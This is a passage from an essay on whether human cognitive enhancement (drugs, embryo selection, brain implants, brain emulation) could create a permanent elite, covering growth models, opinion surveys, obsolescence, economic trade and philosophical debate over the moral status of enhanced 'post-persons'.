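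In most fields p seems to be below 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Enhancement might be an exception because it could improve the researchers themselves, but nobody has observed this yet.

A lead can also grow because the leaders have something the followers lack, such as money. Someone who earns more because of an enhancement can spend more on the next one and buy enhancements for their children.

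Leaders may also win more positional goods, such as places at top universities, which are worth having because other people lack them. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked Americans about services that would raise a child's chance of getting into a top-100 university from 3% to 5%. Suppose there are only enough places for 3% of children, and that a child who has had the service is always five-thirds as likely to get in as one who hasn't. If one child in ten has it, those children have a 4.7% chance and the rest have 2.8%. If nine in ten have it, those children have a 3.1% chance and the rest have 1.9%. Users are then barely better off than if the service didn't exist, but a child who goes without it is much worse off. A lead can build up when each contest affects the next, since a degree from a top university can lead to an income that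 pays for enhanced children.

Some benefits of enhancement don't depend on being better off than other people. A long, healthy life is good even if everyone has one, and a better memory makes it easier to learn a language no matter how well other people remember things.

Leaders who control the next technology can hold others back as well as advance faster themselves. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians than for its own armed forces. The maker of a brain implant could likewise reserve the best software for favoured users. In 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. But restricted technology often spreads anyway, as the atomic bomb did after four years of a closely guarded American monopoly.

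### A model of a growing lead

Suppose that enhanced people start with a share x₀ of all resources, and that their resources grow faster than everyone else's by a constant rate s. Their share x after t years is then given by

x ÷ (1 − x) = [x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀)] × e^(st).

The left side is the ratio of the enhanced group's resources to everybody else's. If the group starts with 1% of all resources, the initial ratio is 1 to 99, so the group has half once e^(st) reaches 99.

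| Growth advantage s | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 240 | 460 | 679 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 92 | 136 |
| 0.20 | 12 | 23 | 34 |

The enhanced group's share rises slowly at first. With s at 0.05, it takes 48 years to grow from 1% to 10%, but only 44 more to reach 50%. People who judged the danger by the group's current share would therefore tend to notice it late.

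An advantage of five percentage points a year is large but not unprecedented. Thomas Piketty calculated that the world's biggest fortunes grew by almost 7% a year after inflation between 1987 and 2013, while average wealth per adult grew by about 2%. But the people on the rich lists kept changing, and 26 years at that rate would raise a group's share of the total from 1% to less than 4%. China's economy grew about seven points a year faster than America's for three decades after 1980, but largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, which a group already in the lead cannot do.

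An advantage of 20 points for 23 years would be far outside this experience. Drugs and embryo selection seem unlikely to produce one. Whole brain emulation might, because the owner of an emulation could use profits to add workers within minutes.

The model describes only shares, and a group with a shrinking share can still get richer. If unenhanced people's resources grow by 2% a year and enhanced people's by 7%, the unenhanced will have about six times their starting resources after 92 years, even though their share will have fallen from 99% to half. They would be rich by present standards but would have lost a lot of influence, and the enhanced could outbid them for land and anything else in fixed supply.

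The model also assumes that nobody moves between the two groups. If 5% of the remaining unenhanced people adopted the technology each year, only about 1% of the original unenhanced group would still be unenhanced after 92 years. The enhanced group would then own nearly everything, but it would also include almost the whole population.

Taxes could stop the share from rising. Suppose a government takes a fraction r of enhanced people's resources each year and gives it to the unenhanced, who invest it. As long as r is smaller than s, the enhanced group's share settles at

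x = 1 − r ÷ s.

With s at 0.05, a 1% tax would hold the share at 80% and a 2% tax at 60%, while a tax of 5% or more would eventually shrink it to nothing. With s at 0.20, a 2% tax would only hold it at 90%. A tax therefore limits a slow-growing lead much more easily than a fast-growing one. The calculation assumes that enhanced people don't move to another country to avoid the tax or use their growing wealth to get it abolished.

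### Adoption under pressure

How many people get enhanced depends partly on whether they feel they have a choice. In April 2026 Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, told the TED conference in Vancouver that people will resist brain chips for a while after a colleague gets one, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to a Politico article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026). *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes a blunter warning from Kurzweil that if you choose not to upgrade, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

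Most people do not want a brain chip. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that 20% of American adults would want one that helped them process information better, and 78% would not. Those who thought widespread use would be bad for society outnumbered those who thought it would be good by more than four to one. YouGov (2024) found that 20% of respondents across 17 countries and territories would consider a brain chip, from 11% in the United States and Britain to 38% in India, where it surveyed only city dwellers.

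Many people who say no to an implant expect to feel pressure to get one anyway. Six in ten Americans in the Pew survey thought most people would feel they had to get an implant if implants became widespread. More than half said chips would be more acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off, or if the chips didn't require surgery, so devices with those features could persuade some of the reluctant.

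Embryo selection is more popular. *Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (Haining, Toh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of people surveyed in Singapore were more likely than not to select an embryo for a better chance of university admission. Meyer's team had found 38% in the United States. For gene editing, the figures were 47% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. The questions described the service as safe and asked people to imagine they were already having IVF, which removes much of the trouble and most of the cost.

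These opinions are not very settled. In a survey by Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Americans who read about possible problems before giving their view approved less often than those who read about them afterwards. Most of the difference came from more people being unsure, and only slightly more disapproved. Support also depends on the purpose of the screening. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports that nearly three-quarters of Americans supported screening embryos for disease risks, while only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease.

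Low demand for enhancement protects unenhanced people less than it might seem to. In the growth model, the enhanced group starts with only 1% of resources, and even in the most reluctant countries 11% of people would consider a chip. Polls can cast doubt on Phoenix's prediction that nearly everyone will give in, but they can't rule out a small leading group.

Enhancement will widen existing gaps if people who are already clever are keener on it, but may narrow them if less able people are keener. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, tested both ideas in two studies with about 400 people in total. Intelligence did not consistently predict willingness to use enhancement, while an interest in science fiction did, slightly. Money may matter more. People in Singapore were asked how likely they would be to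 use embryo selection if it were free. The average answer was 65% in households earning at least 10,000 Singapore dollars a month and 54% in poorer households. If these answers predict behaviour, free access would not remove the whole difference between rich and poor.

Moral objections may also slow adoption. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) found that Germans in their experiments were more willing to use a brain-computer interface to restore an ability than to extend one, and that moral judgements accounted for the difference. These judgements may not cause the reluctance, because people who dislike a device for other reasons may also call it wrong. Such objections can also fade quickly. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans said test-tube babies would be against God's will. By 1978, when the first was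 born, more than half said they would use IVF if they could not have children otherwise.

Phoenix's comparison with smartphones is still poor. American ownership rose from 35% in 2011 to around 90% in 2023, but a phone is useful on the first day, needs no surgery and is easy to stop using. Laser eye surgery is closer to an implant. It has been available in the United States since the 1990s, takes a few minutes and works well for most patients, yet most people who need glasses still wear them. Glasses are good enough, just as AI on an ordinary screen may be good enough for people who don't want an implant.

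Phoenix is most likely to be right about work. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* suggests that employers could require workers to use brain devices, and that workers might feel compelled to use them even without a requirement, to compete with enhanced colleagues. Some American states have already banned employers from requiring implanted microchips. A similar ban on requiring brain devices wouldn't remove the pressure to compete. If enhanced accountants do the same work in half the time, clients will choose them, and an unenhanced accountant will have to accept lower fees or leave the profession. The technology analyst R. Ray Wang (2026) asserts a right to be "purely human without mods", but that right wouldn't protect the unenhanced accountant's income.

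### The enhanced rat race

People who enhance themselves may not stay ahead for long. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow begins with the experience of buying a phone or camera knowing a better one will come out within months. If brains went out of date as quickly, people would outperform everyone else for two or three years in their early twenties and then spend the rest of their lives falling behind. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race".

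If each year's newborns had an average IQ one point higher than the previous year's, the average 40-year-old would score 20 points below the average 20-year-old and higher than only about 9% of 20-year-olds. Longer lives would make this worse, because people would spend more years behind younger generations.

How far enhanced people pull ahead depends largely on whether they can update their enhancements. They could replace an exoskeleton or switch to a better drug, but someone born from a selected embryo can't have that selection redone. Some brain implants may work well only if surgeons insert them in early childhood, while the brain is still adapting quickly, as is already the case with cochlear implants for deaf children. Surgery can also leave scar tissue that rules out implanting a later model.

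Price is another obstacle to updating. A given phone feature gets cheaper over time, but the newest phone always costs about the same. Sparrow expects the same of enhancements, so some people might spend their savings on the newest enhancement once and never be able to afford the newest one again. A government that wanted to keep everyone up to date would have to enhance the whole population again every few years.

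An obsolete enhancement can be worse than none. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave them direct access to the internet. The manufacturer then goes out of business, and the implant fails. Something similar has already happened to patients. Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019, leaving more than 350 blind people with devices it would no longer properly support.

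Prospective parents also face a dilemma. On Sparrow's assumptions, they will always have a reason to wait a little longer, because their child will get a better enhancement, but if they wait too long they will have no child. Olson (2026) reports in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment the children's intelligence.

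Sparrow concludes that it may be rational to want nobody to have enhancements that can't be updated, even though each person would have good reason to use them if they were available. This is a collective action problem, like a concert where everyone stands up to see better and nobody sees any better. So the fact that people choose enhancements doesn't prove they are glad to have the option. People who only wanted better health or memory for its own sake would still have to compete with successors with better enhancements, so the problem doesn't depend on vanity.

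Sparrow accepts that the argument works only if enhancements improve quickly. If they improved over decades, people would grow out of date about as slowly as they do now. Something like a slow rat race has already taken place. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, so a 40-year-old often competed with 20-year-olds who were about six points ahead. Few people noticed, partly because experience counts for a lot at work and partly because the gains on tests overstated the gains in practical ability.

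Embryo selection is currently closer to this slow race than to the fast one. Since 2019, better genetic scores have raised the predicted gain from choosing among ten embryos by only about 0.3 points a year, and that method's gains have an upper limit. A fast race would need something much more powerful, such as iterated embryo selection.

Obsolescence also weakens step 4. If every cohort overtakes the one before, the first people to enhance themselves will be the first to fall behind, so they can't form a permanent elite through ability alone. A lasting elite would have to be families that kept buying the newest enhancements for their children, or organisations that kept hiring the most recently enhanced people.

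### Competition and what people value

Rapid competition may also change what the winners are like. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom argues that we can't assume evolution will keep producing things worth having just because it has produced love, music and consciousness. These spread because they helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, or came along with something that did, and under different conditions they could become a handicap.

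In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, an uploaded mind might discover that a standard program does arithmetic better than its own circuits, and then find the same for language, planning and other abilities. Each replacement makes the upload more competitive. Once every part has been replaced, the result may be a very productive system of modules in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. Art, humour and play may have evolved partly as ways to show off one's qualities, and minds that could prove their qualities more easily would have less use for them.

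The growth model gives an idea of how long this might take. If most uploads spent a tenth of their income on things that didn't make them more competitive, their resources would grow by 18% a year, compared with 20% for uploads that only worked. Those that only worked would go from 1% of all resources to half after 230 years. This could happen even if no one wanted it and each mind was only trying to keep up.

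Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, fears that as technology removes the constraints on human life, people who discard whatever they no longer need will outcompete the rest. Sotala compares this to a 1960s experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with the enzyme and raw materials needed to copy it, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. The virus no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands had an advantage because they were quicker to copy. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length.

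But the short strands could thrive only because the researchers kept supplying the enzyme, and they could not have copied themselves outside the tube. Minds stripped down for one kind of work could be just as fragile if conditions changed, so competition in an unpredictable world may favour broader minds. Unlike RNA, people can also see where competition is heading and make rules against it. Bostrom thought that such rules would hold in the long run only if a single authority could enforce them everywhere, because otherwise the competition would move to wherever they didn't apply.

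These doubts make the outcome less certain, but they are no reason to trust that competition will produce a good one. According to Torres, Google's co-founder Larry Page has imagined a competition for resources among many kinds of intelligence, in which "the best would win". The winners would be the best at getting resources, but might not be better in any other way.

### Trade and inequality

In 2017 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that enhancement could cause inequality to increase hugely unless governments acted in advance. Differences in intelligence between people are fairly small compared with the gap between humans and the next most intelligent species. If people could buy intelligence, the richest might become many times as productive as everyone else, and they would have a strong incentive to keep buying so that other rich people didn't overtake them.

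Korinek and Stiglitz expect people who can't afford the latest version to rely on older technology that has entered the public domain. The faster technology improves, the worse that older version will be by comparison. A patent lasts 20 years, so if an enhancement became 3% more powerful each year, the newest version would be about 1.8 times as powerful as the one whose patent had just run out. At 10% a year it would be about 7 times as powerful, and at 20% about 38 times. A delay that is tolerable for ordinary medicines could be very harmful for enhancements.

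The usual economic reply is that unenhanced people would still have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an enhanced engineer can design ten parts or cook five meals in an hour, while an unenhanced cook can design one part or cook two meals. The engineer is better at both, but if one meal trades for one part, both gain from trading. An hour of designing gets the engineer ten meals instead of the five she could cook herself, and an hour of cooking gets the cook two parts instead of the one he could design.

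This is a good reason not to expect mass unemployment just because some people become much more able, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work after the tractor arrived, but the work of many was worth less than their feed. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The cook's position also depends on the engineer's time being scarce, but an emulation of the engineer could be copied until there were enough copies to do all the designing and all the cooking.

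Korinek and Stiglitz describe how that might happen. At first, cheap and productive AI, or people enhanced so much that they were effectively a separate species, would make goods cheaper and benefit almost everybody. As the AIs or enhanced people multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy, which unenhanced people also need. Unenhanced people might not starve, but they might decide they couldn't afford children, and so their numbers would fall. If they kept enough land, energy and shares, however, the same rise in prices would make them richer. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that they would sell these assets too early, and suggest that the law may have to stop them.

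### How earlier technologies spread

Past technologies give some reason to hope that enhancement will reach everyone. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention. Newer technologies spread faster. Mobile phones reached most of the world's poor within a few decades, and ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users less than four years after its launch.

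Torres cites that last figure as evidence that a merge with AI has begun, but also predicts that the technology's owners will never let the masses join them. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company with 900 million users has found that selling to the masses pays, and would probably want to sell them enhancements too. The worry makes more sense if it is about ownership, because customers can rent a technology for years without any say over how it develops or who receives the next version.

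A technology can also reach a place without being widely used there. A village with one shared computer, for example, counts as having adopted computers. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use them has grown. This widening gap in use accounts for most of the growth in the income gap between them since 1820.

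Some prices fall much faster than others. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. But an American couple who want to choose between embryos also need IVF, which still typically costs more than $15,000 a cycle, nearly half a century after the first IVF birth. Genome sequencing became cheap because machines do the work, while IVF takes hours of skilled labour. Enhancements that people can download should therefore become cheap much faster than those that need a surgeon or an embryologist.

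### When a lead becomes permanent

A lead is permanent if followers can never close it and nobody can take it away. Followers must be unable to copy the enhancement, or must always get it too late to catch up. The leaders must also escape Sparrow's rat race by updating themselves or by making sure their successors get the newest version. And the rest of society must be unable to tax or regulate the lead away, which is more likely if the leaders no longer need other people as workers, customers or soldiers. Even if enhancement reached a natural limit and the lead stopped growing, an old elite could stay on top by refusing to share the enhancement.

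| Route | Could followers copy it? | Could users update it? | Would leaders still need other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes, within years | Usually | Yes |
| Embryo selection | Yes, but only for their children | No | Yes |
| Brain implants | Yes, if the maker sells to them | Software easily, hardware by surgery | Yes |
| AI used through a screen | Yes, if its owners allow access | Yes | Less as AI does more of the work |
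| Whole brain emulation | Only with the method and enough computers | Yes | Much less, because copies can do most work |

Drugs and embryo selection fall far short of meeting all these conditions. Implants could produce a lasting lead if one company or government controlled the software and kept the best of it for itself. Emulation comes closest to meeting the conditions, and its first owners might gain a decisive advantage before lawmakers had time to respond.

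Even then, they would need computers, electricity to run them and somewhere to put them, and at first they would depend on ordinary people and ordinary law for all three. Unenhanced people would have the most bargaining power at that stage, while the leaders still had a small share and depended heavily on others.

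## What enhanced people would owe the unenhanced, and how they might treat them

Once the leaders can manage without other people's work, the unenhanced will depend on the leaders' goodwill and on whatever rights the unenhanced can still enforce. According to step 5 of the argument, the unenhanced will then lose security, standing or influence. This could happen even if the enhanced are scrupulously fair, because they might have a higher moral status that entitles them to put themselves first. It could also happen if they have no such entitlement and put themselves first out of ordinary selfishness.

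### Threshold and scalar views

Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests and rights must count in others' decisions. Most people think dogs have some, because it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun, but less than a child, whom they would save from a fire first. Scalar views hold that moral status rises with some capacity, such as reasoning, while threshold views hold that everyone with enough of the capacity has the same status.

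The philosopher Allen Buchanan defends a threshold view, on which persons have their moral status because they can act on reasons and hold one another accountable, and being better at this does not raise their status. In *Can There Be Post-Persons*, Neiders (2015) compares this to a driving licence, which gives good and mediocre drivers the same rights. If Buchanan is right, radical enhancement could produce far more capable persons, but they would have the same moral status as everyone else.

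A scalar view has awkward consequences even without enhancement. People already differ a lot in how well they reason, so if every improvement raised a person's moral status, hospitals would have a reason to favor patients who reason better. Threshold views are puzzling too. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, cites the philosopher Stan Husi, who finds it implausible that losing enough of a capacity should make a huge difference to someone's status while gaining any amount makes none.

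One reply is that moral status works like a driving licence. Anyone who can drive safely and follow the rules may use the road, and a racing driver's exceptional skill brings no greater right to it. Similarly, if someone can understand reasons, however slowly, others owe them reasons instead of just pushing them around. This explains why ordinary differences in ability don't affect status, but it doesn't prove that no greater difference ever could. Neither view easily explains the status of babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who cannot hold anyone accountable but whom most people regard as moral equals.

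### Agar's argument for post-persons

A post-person is a hypothetical being with a higher moral status than a person. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Nicholas Agar argues that post-persons are possible even if moral status has thresholds. He calls a threshold weak if small improvements beyond it change nothing but large ones may. For example, a language school puts students with quite different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. If personhood is a weak threshold, everyone alive today could have equal moral status and radically enhanced people could still have a higher one.

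It is wrong to kill a person for the benefit of others, but most people allow exceptions. Agar, following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, thinks it acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power plant if that is the only way to stop the reactor from destroying a town. A post-person might have stronger protection than a person does, so that it would be wrong to sacrifice one even to save a town of ordinary people.

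Buchanan objects that no one can say what capacity would give a being a higher moral status than persons. Agar replies that this is to be expected. A mouse that understood moral reasoning well enough to see why persons have a higher status than mice would itself be a person. In the same way, he argues, people could not fully understand why post-persons had a higher status than they did, and would have to defer to minds that reason better. Agar already does this in mathematics, where he accepts that 0.999... equals 1 although it still seems absurd to him.

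Agar uses an inductive argument to predict what those better minds would conclude. People already recognise three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. We know of no limit to how far practical reasoning can improve. Since three levels exist within the small range of minds we have seen, it would be surprising if the vast range above us contained no fourth. Agar considers this stronger than the argument that intelligent life on Earth makes intelligent life elsewhere probable, because that argument starts from only one case.

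Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, reject Agar's comparison between inferring a higher moral status and inferring intelligent aliens. Someone who infers intelligent aliens from intelligent humans expects another example of something already known, whereas Agar infers an unknown kind of status from different known kinds. He also has only two levels to start from, animals and persons, because a rock has no interests that anyone could save or sacrifice. His inference might work if the known levels lay along a single scale. But in his account, animals have status because they can feel and persons because they can reason, so nobody has seen status rise because one of these capacities grew. Mihailov and Dragomir add that moral progress has usually meant extending equal status to more people, as with women's rights and disability rights.

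The philosopher Michael Hauskeller doubts that higher ability brings higher moral status. Hauskeller thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing anyone does can hurt it. If that is right, people who claim a higher status have to explain which of their capacities matters and why, and can't just say that nobody else would understand.

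Another weakness of the appeal to cleverer minds is that enhanced people would have a lot to gain from deciding that they mattered more, while mathematicians have nothing to gain from 0.999... being equal to 1. Even Aristotle, one of the best reasoners of the ancient world, argued that some people are slaves by nature. Agar's argument shows that post-persons are hard to rule out, but it gives little reason to think they are likely.

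### Supreme opportunities

Agar thinks even a moderate chance of creating post-persons makes radical enhancement wrong, though not moderate enhancement. He assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would treat persons exactly as they deserved, but he worries about what persons would deserve once post-persons existed.

In a "supreme emergency", like the one at the power plant, it can be right to sacrifice a few people to prevent a disaster. Agar calls a chance to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone a "supreme opportunity". At present, doctors may not perform a lethal experiment on an unwilling person, no matter how many others it would help. Agar considers two explanations. One is that the ability to reason protects a person regardless of who else exists. The other is that persons are protected because nobody has a higher status, in which case they would lose that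 protection as soon as post-persons existed.

Agar finds the explanation based on rank more likely, because people generally think it acceptable to sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status. They feed carrots to rabbits, and they perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons could be justified in experimenting on persons for the same reason, and persons might be especially useful subjects because they would be closely related to post-persons.

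The unenhanced victims would probably get little in return. Monkeys have contributed to research on Parkinson's disease, but people would object fiercely if a doctor put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for treatment. Agar expects post-persons to meet all their own needs before they spend anything on persons. Since nobody has a duty to create beings with such demanding claims, Agar concludes that people should avoid creating them.

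However, carrots and monkeys fit both explanations, because they rank below persons and also can't reason about right and wrong. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know how to treat a being that can reason about right and wrong but ranks below another, and no one has encountered such a being. The argument also assumes that lethal experiments on monkeys are justified. Anyone who thinks these experiments are wrong has no reason to accept that post-persons could do the same to people.

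Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but denies that creating them would be wrong. Douglas points out that people often mistreat animals, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone, so a fair comparison would be with a world in which people treated animals only in morally justified ways. Animals in that world might receive enough compensation for any harm to be no worse off than if humans did not exist.

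Douglas also asks us to imagine a world with all of today's animals but no people. Adding people would make the animals worse off, but it might still be right, because many of those people would have rich and fulfilling lives. Post-persons might have even better lives, and existing people who became post-persons would gain extra protection. Hauskeller agrees that creating post-persons wouldn't be wrong, even if they had a higher status.

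If animals would lose nothing in a just world, the unenhanced may have nothing to fear from post-persons who are just, and step 5 looks weaker. The thought experiment about a world without people is less reassuring for the unenhanced, because its conclusion is only that other people's gains could justify making them worse off. Someone who expected to stay unenhanced could agree with Douglas and still have a selfish reason to vote against creating post-persons.

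### Rationing a scarce treatment

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who will soon die without it. The unenhanced patient would gain 30 years of life and the enhanced patient, who is older, would gain 25. If both have equal moral status and the doctors choose by benefit, the unenhanced patient gets the dose. On a scalar view, the doctors might multiply each benefit by the patient's status. If the enhanced patient's status is 1.5 times as high, 25 years count as 37.5, and the enhanced patient gets the dose. If the gap in status were as wide as the one between people and monkeys, the enhanced patient would probably get it even for a much smaller benefit.

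The two views differ less if enhancement lengthens life. Suppose there are 100 doses for 80 enhanced patients, who would each gain 60 years, and 120 unenhanced patients, who would each gain 30.

| Rule | Enhanced patients treated | Unenhanced patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status, with a lottery | About 40 | About 60 |
| Equal status, saving the most years of life | 80 | 20 |
| Higher status for the enhanced, saving the most status-weighted years | 80 | 20 |
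| Post-persons first | 80 | 20 |

So a rule that values everyone's years equally can be just as bad for the unenhanced as one that ranks them below the enhanced. If 20 more enhanced patients arrived, every rule except the lottery would leave the unenhanced with nothing. Hospitals already use rules that could have this effect. In the United States, the best fifth of donated kidneys generally go first to the fifth of patients whom doctors expect to live longest after a transplant. That rule would favour enhanced people if they lived longer, although nobody designed it to do so.

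In the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), Ron Sandler argues that the unenhanced would keep their moral status as long as they kept their capacities and relationships. A commenter replied that if most chickens became as capable as chimpanzees, ordinary chickens would keep their status but would now come last when food was scarce. Sandler conceded the point and compared it to population growth, which can shrink each person's fair share without wronging anyone. But he thought it would be wrong to deliberately create a situation in which some had to be sacrificed for others.

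Gray would instead give priority to unenhanced people. Enhanced people may one day control their own moods and pain directly, perhaps with light-sensitive proteins that let a computer switch particular neurons on or off. Gray ties moral status to vulnerability, so on this view people with such control would have a lower status than the rest of us. It seems right to give a scarce painkiller to the patient who can't turn the pain down, but that patient's greater need explains the choice without any difference in status. And two patients who need a life-saving drug will both die without it, even if one of them can control their mood and pain.

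Equal status therefore protects the unenhanced only if the hospital also limits how much a longer life counts. For example, it could choose patients by lottery, or count only the first 30 years of each patient's benefit and draw lots to break ties. Either rule would save fewer years of life overall, which people would have to accept for the sake of fairness.

### Would the enhanced respect equal rights?

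Even if the enhanced have no right to put themselves first, they may do so anyway. In *Transhumanism*, a short essay for *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama called the movement for radical enhancement one of the world's most dangerous ideas and warned that equality might be its first victim. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, women and black people did not count. It took long political struggles to establish that being human is enough for equal rights. Fukuyama thought this achievement rested on a belief that everyone shares a human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. If some people altered that essence, they might claim greater rights.

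Bostrom (2004) replied in a paper with the same main title, *Transhumanism*, that this argument needs three doubtful assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only those who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. Buchanan's threshold view shows that equal rights do not require such an essence. But Fukuyama may be right about politics, because campaigners have often relied on a sense of shared humanity. British opponents of the slave trade, for example, used the slogan "Am I not a man and a brother?" That appeal might have less effect on people who no longer thought of the unenhanced as their own kind.

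Kornienko (2025) notes in *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* that many critics of genetic enhancement worry about fairness or a child's autonomy. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, however, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) expected a genetically altered species to see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. They thought ordinary humans might attack first, out of fear. To prevent this, they proposed an international treaty against reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic changes. In a passage that Neiders quotes, Annas said that the altered humans would "inevitably" come to regard ordinary humans as a subspecies.

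A first strike between enhanced and unenhanced people is far from inevitable, but the fear of one is serious because it doesn't require either side to be cruel. Each side could alarm the other by arming itself for protection. But people would have to know which side they were on, which would be difficult if modifications formed a continuum and many families included both enhanced and unenhanced people. Inheritable changes would also take decades to spread.

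Russell Blackford argues in *Proteus, meet Leviathan* (Blackford, 2005) that people invented morality so that they could live together, with the help of evolved capacities for empathy, sympathy and fair bargaining. He concludes that societies should avoid creating intelligent beings who can't empathise with ordinary people, or with whom ordinary people can't empathise. They should also avoid too large a gap in capability between enhanced and unenhanced people, because it could strain the social contract. Blackford thinks genocide is a high risk only if unwise enhancements become widespread or if people create beings for whom they feel no empathy.

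This account separates two dangers that Annas and colleagues treat as one. A memory implant would leave someone's face and feelings much the same, so friends could still read them, but it might make that person less dependent on other people's cooperation. An emulation without a face could lose the everyday bonds of empathy even if it were no more intelligent than anyone else. Blackford doesn't say how large a capability gap would be too large. But the laboratory players cooperated less when they knew their partners were less intelligent, which suggests that the strain could begin well within the normal human range.

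### Animals, conquest and talent

These predictions rest largely on analogies. The treatment of animals shows that a stronger group can cause a great deal of suffering when it benefits and the victims can't fight back. Most people feel some sympathy for animals and still buy meat from factory farms. But unenhanced people, unlike farm animals, could hire lawyers, go on strike and explain what was happening to them, and some might have grown up with enhanced brothers and sisters. Enhanced people may also have little use for human bodies, despite Agar's example of medical experiments. Wild animals may be a better comparison, since many lose their habitat to roads and farms although nobody wishes them harm. The unenhanced could similarly lose land and energy to people who were indifferent to them.

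Colonial conquest is a closer comparison in one way, because both sides were human. Annas (2000), in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*, links the Crusades and Columbus to a long human habit of labelling enemies subhuman, and fears that a "better" species would make that habit deadlier. People don't need a biological difference to commit atrocities. Greater power, something worth taking and a convenient belief about the victims have been enough. Official declarations also have limits. In 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the peoples of the Americas were truly human and must not be enslaved, but colonists went on exploiting them for centuries.

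Conquerors, however, usually came from far away and had no shared law that gave them duties to their victims. Enhanced and unenhanced people would mostly start out as fellow citizens, with the same courts and police. That would help protect the unenhanced but would not guarantee their safety, since many of the killers in Rwanda in 1994 had been their victims' neighbours. In the Americas, diseases that Europeans brought also caused a large share of the deaths, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be for enhancement.

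The way democracies treat existing differences in talent gives more cause for hope. Brilliant scientists and people who struggle to read have one vote each. According to an essay published by IEET, it is doubtful that people have an equal capacity for moral agency, but it still makes sense to embrace social equality. Societies largely assume that adult citizens can tell right from wrong and run their own lives. If equality is partly a practical arrangement, it can last even when some people turn out to be much more able than others.

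But an arrangement can also end when powerful people stop benefiting from it. Until 1948, British law gave graduates of certain universities a second vote, to elect special members of parliament, even though the gap in ability between graduates and everyone else was tiny compared with the gap radical enhancement could create. Talent is also fairly unpredictable, and gifted people often have ordinary parents and children, so they have a reason to protect the rights of less able people. Families that could buy the newest enhancement for every generation would have much less reason to do so.

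### Equal rights with less influence

The unenhanced could keep every legal right and still lose political influence. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed changes to American policy with what different groups wanted. After accounting for the wishes of wealthy people and organised interest groups, they found that those of average citizens had almost no separate effect on government policy. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree about roughly nine in ten policies, so ordinary people usually get what they want anyway.

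This reply would be less comforting in a society divided between enhanced and unenhanced people. Rich and middle-income Americans have similar bodies and lifespans, so they want many of the same things from hospitals and schools. Someone who expected to live for 200 years and could learn a language in a week might want very different things. The unenhanced would then get their way when the enhanced happened to agree with them, but would have little influence when they disagreed.

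Buchanan defends equal status but worries about exclusion. In his card-game analogy, as Gray describes it, Bridge players may leave out someone who can only play Go Fish, since that person can't contribute to the game. Enhanced people might likewise organise business and politics around abilities that only they had. They might also act as guardians to everyone else, as parents do for children, who have full moral status but no vote. The unenhanced could be well looked after, like the inhabitants of Bernal's human zoo. But the card-game analogy understates the harm of exclusion, because someone who can't play Bridge can join another game, while the unenhanced would still have to live under the laws and in the economy that the enhanced had designed.

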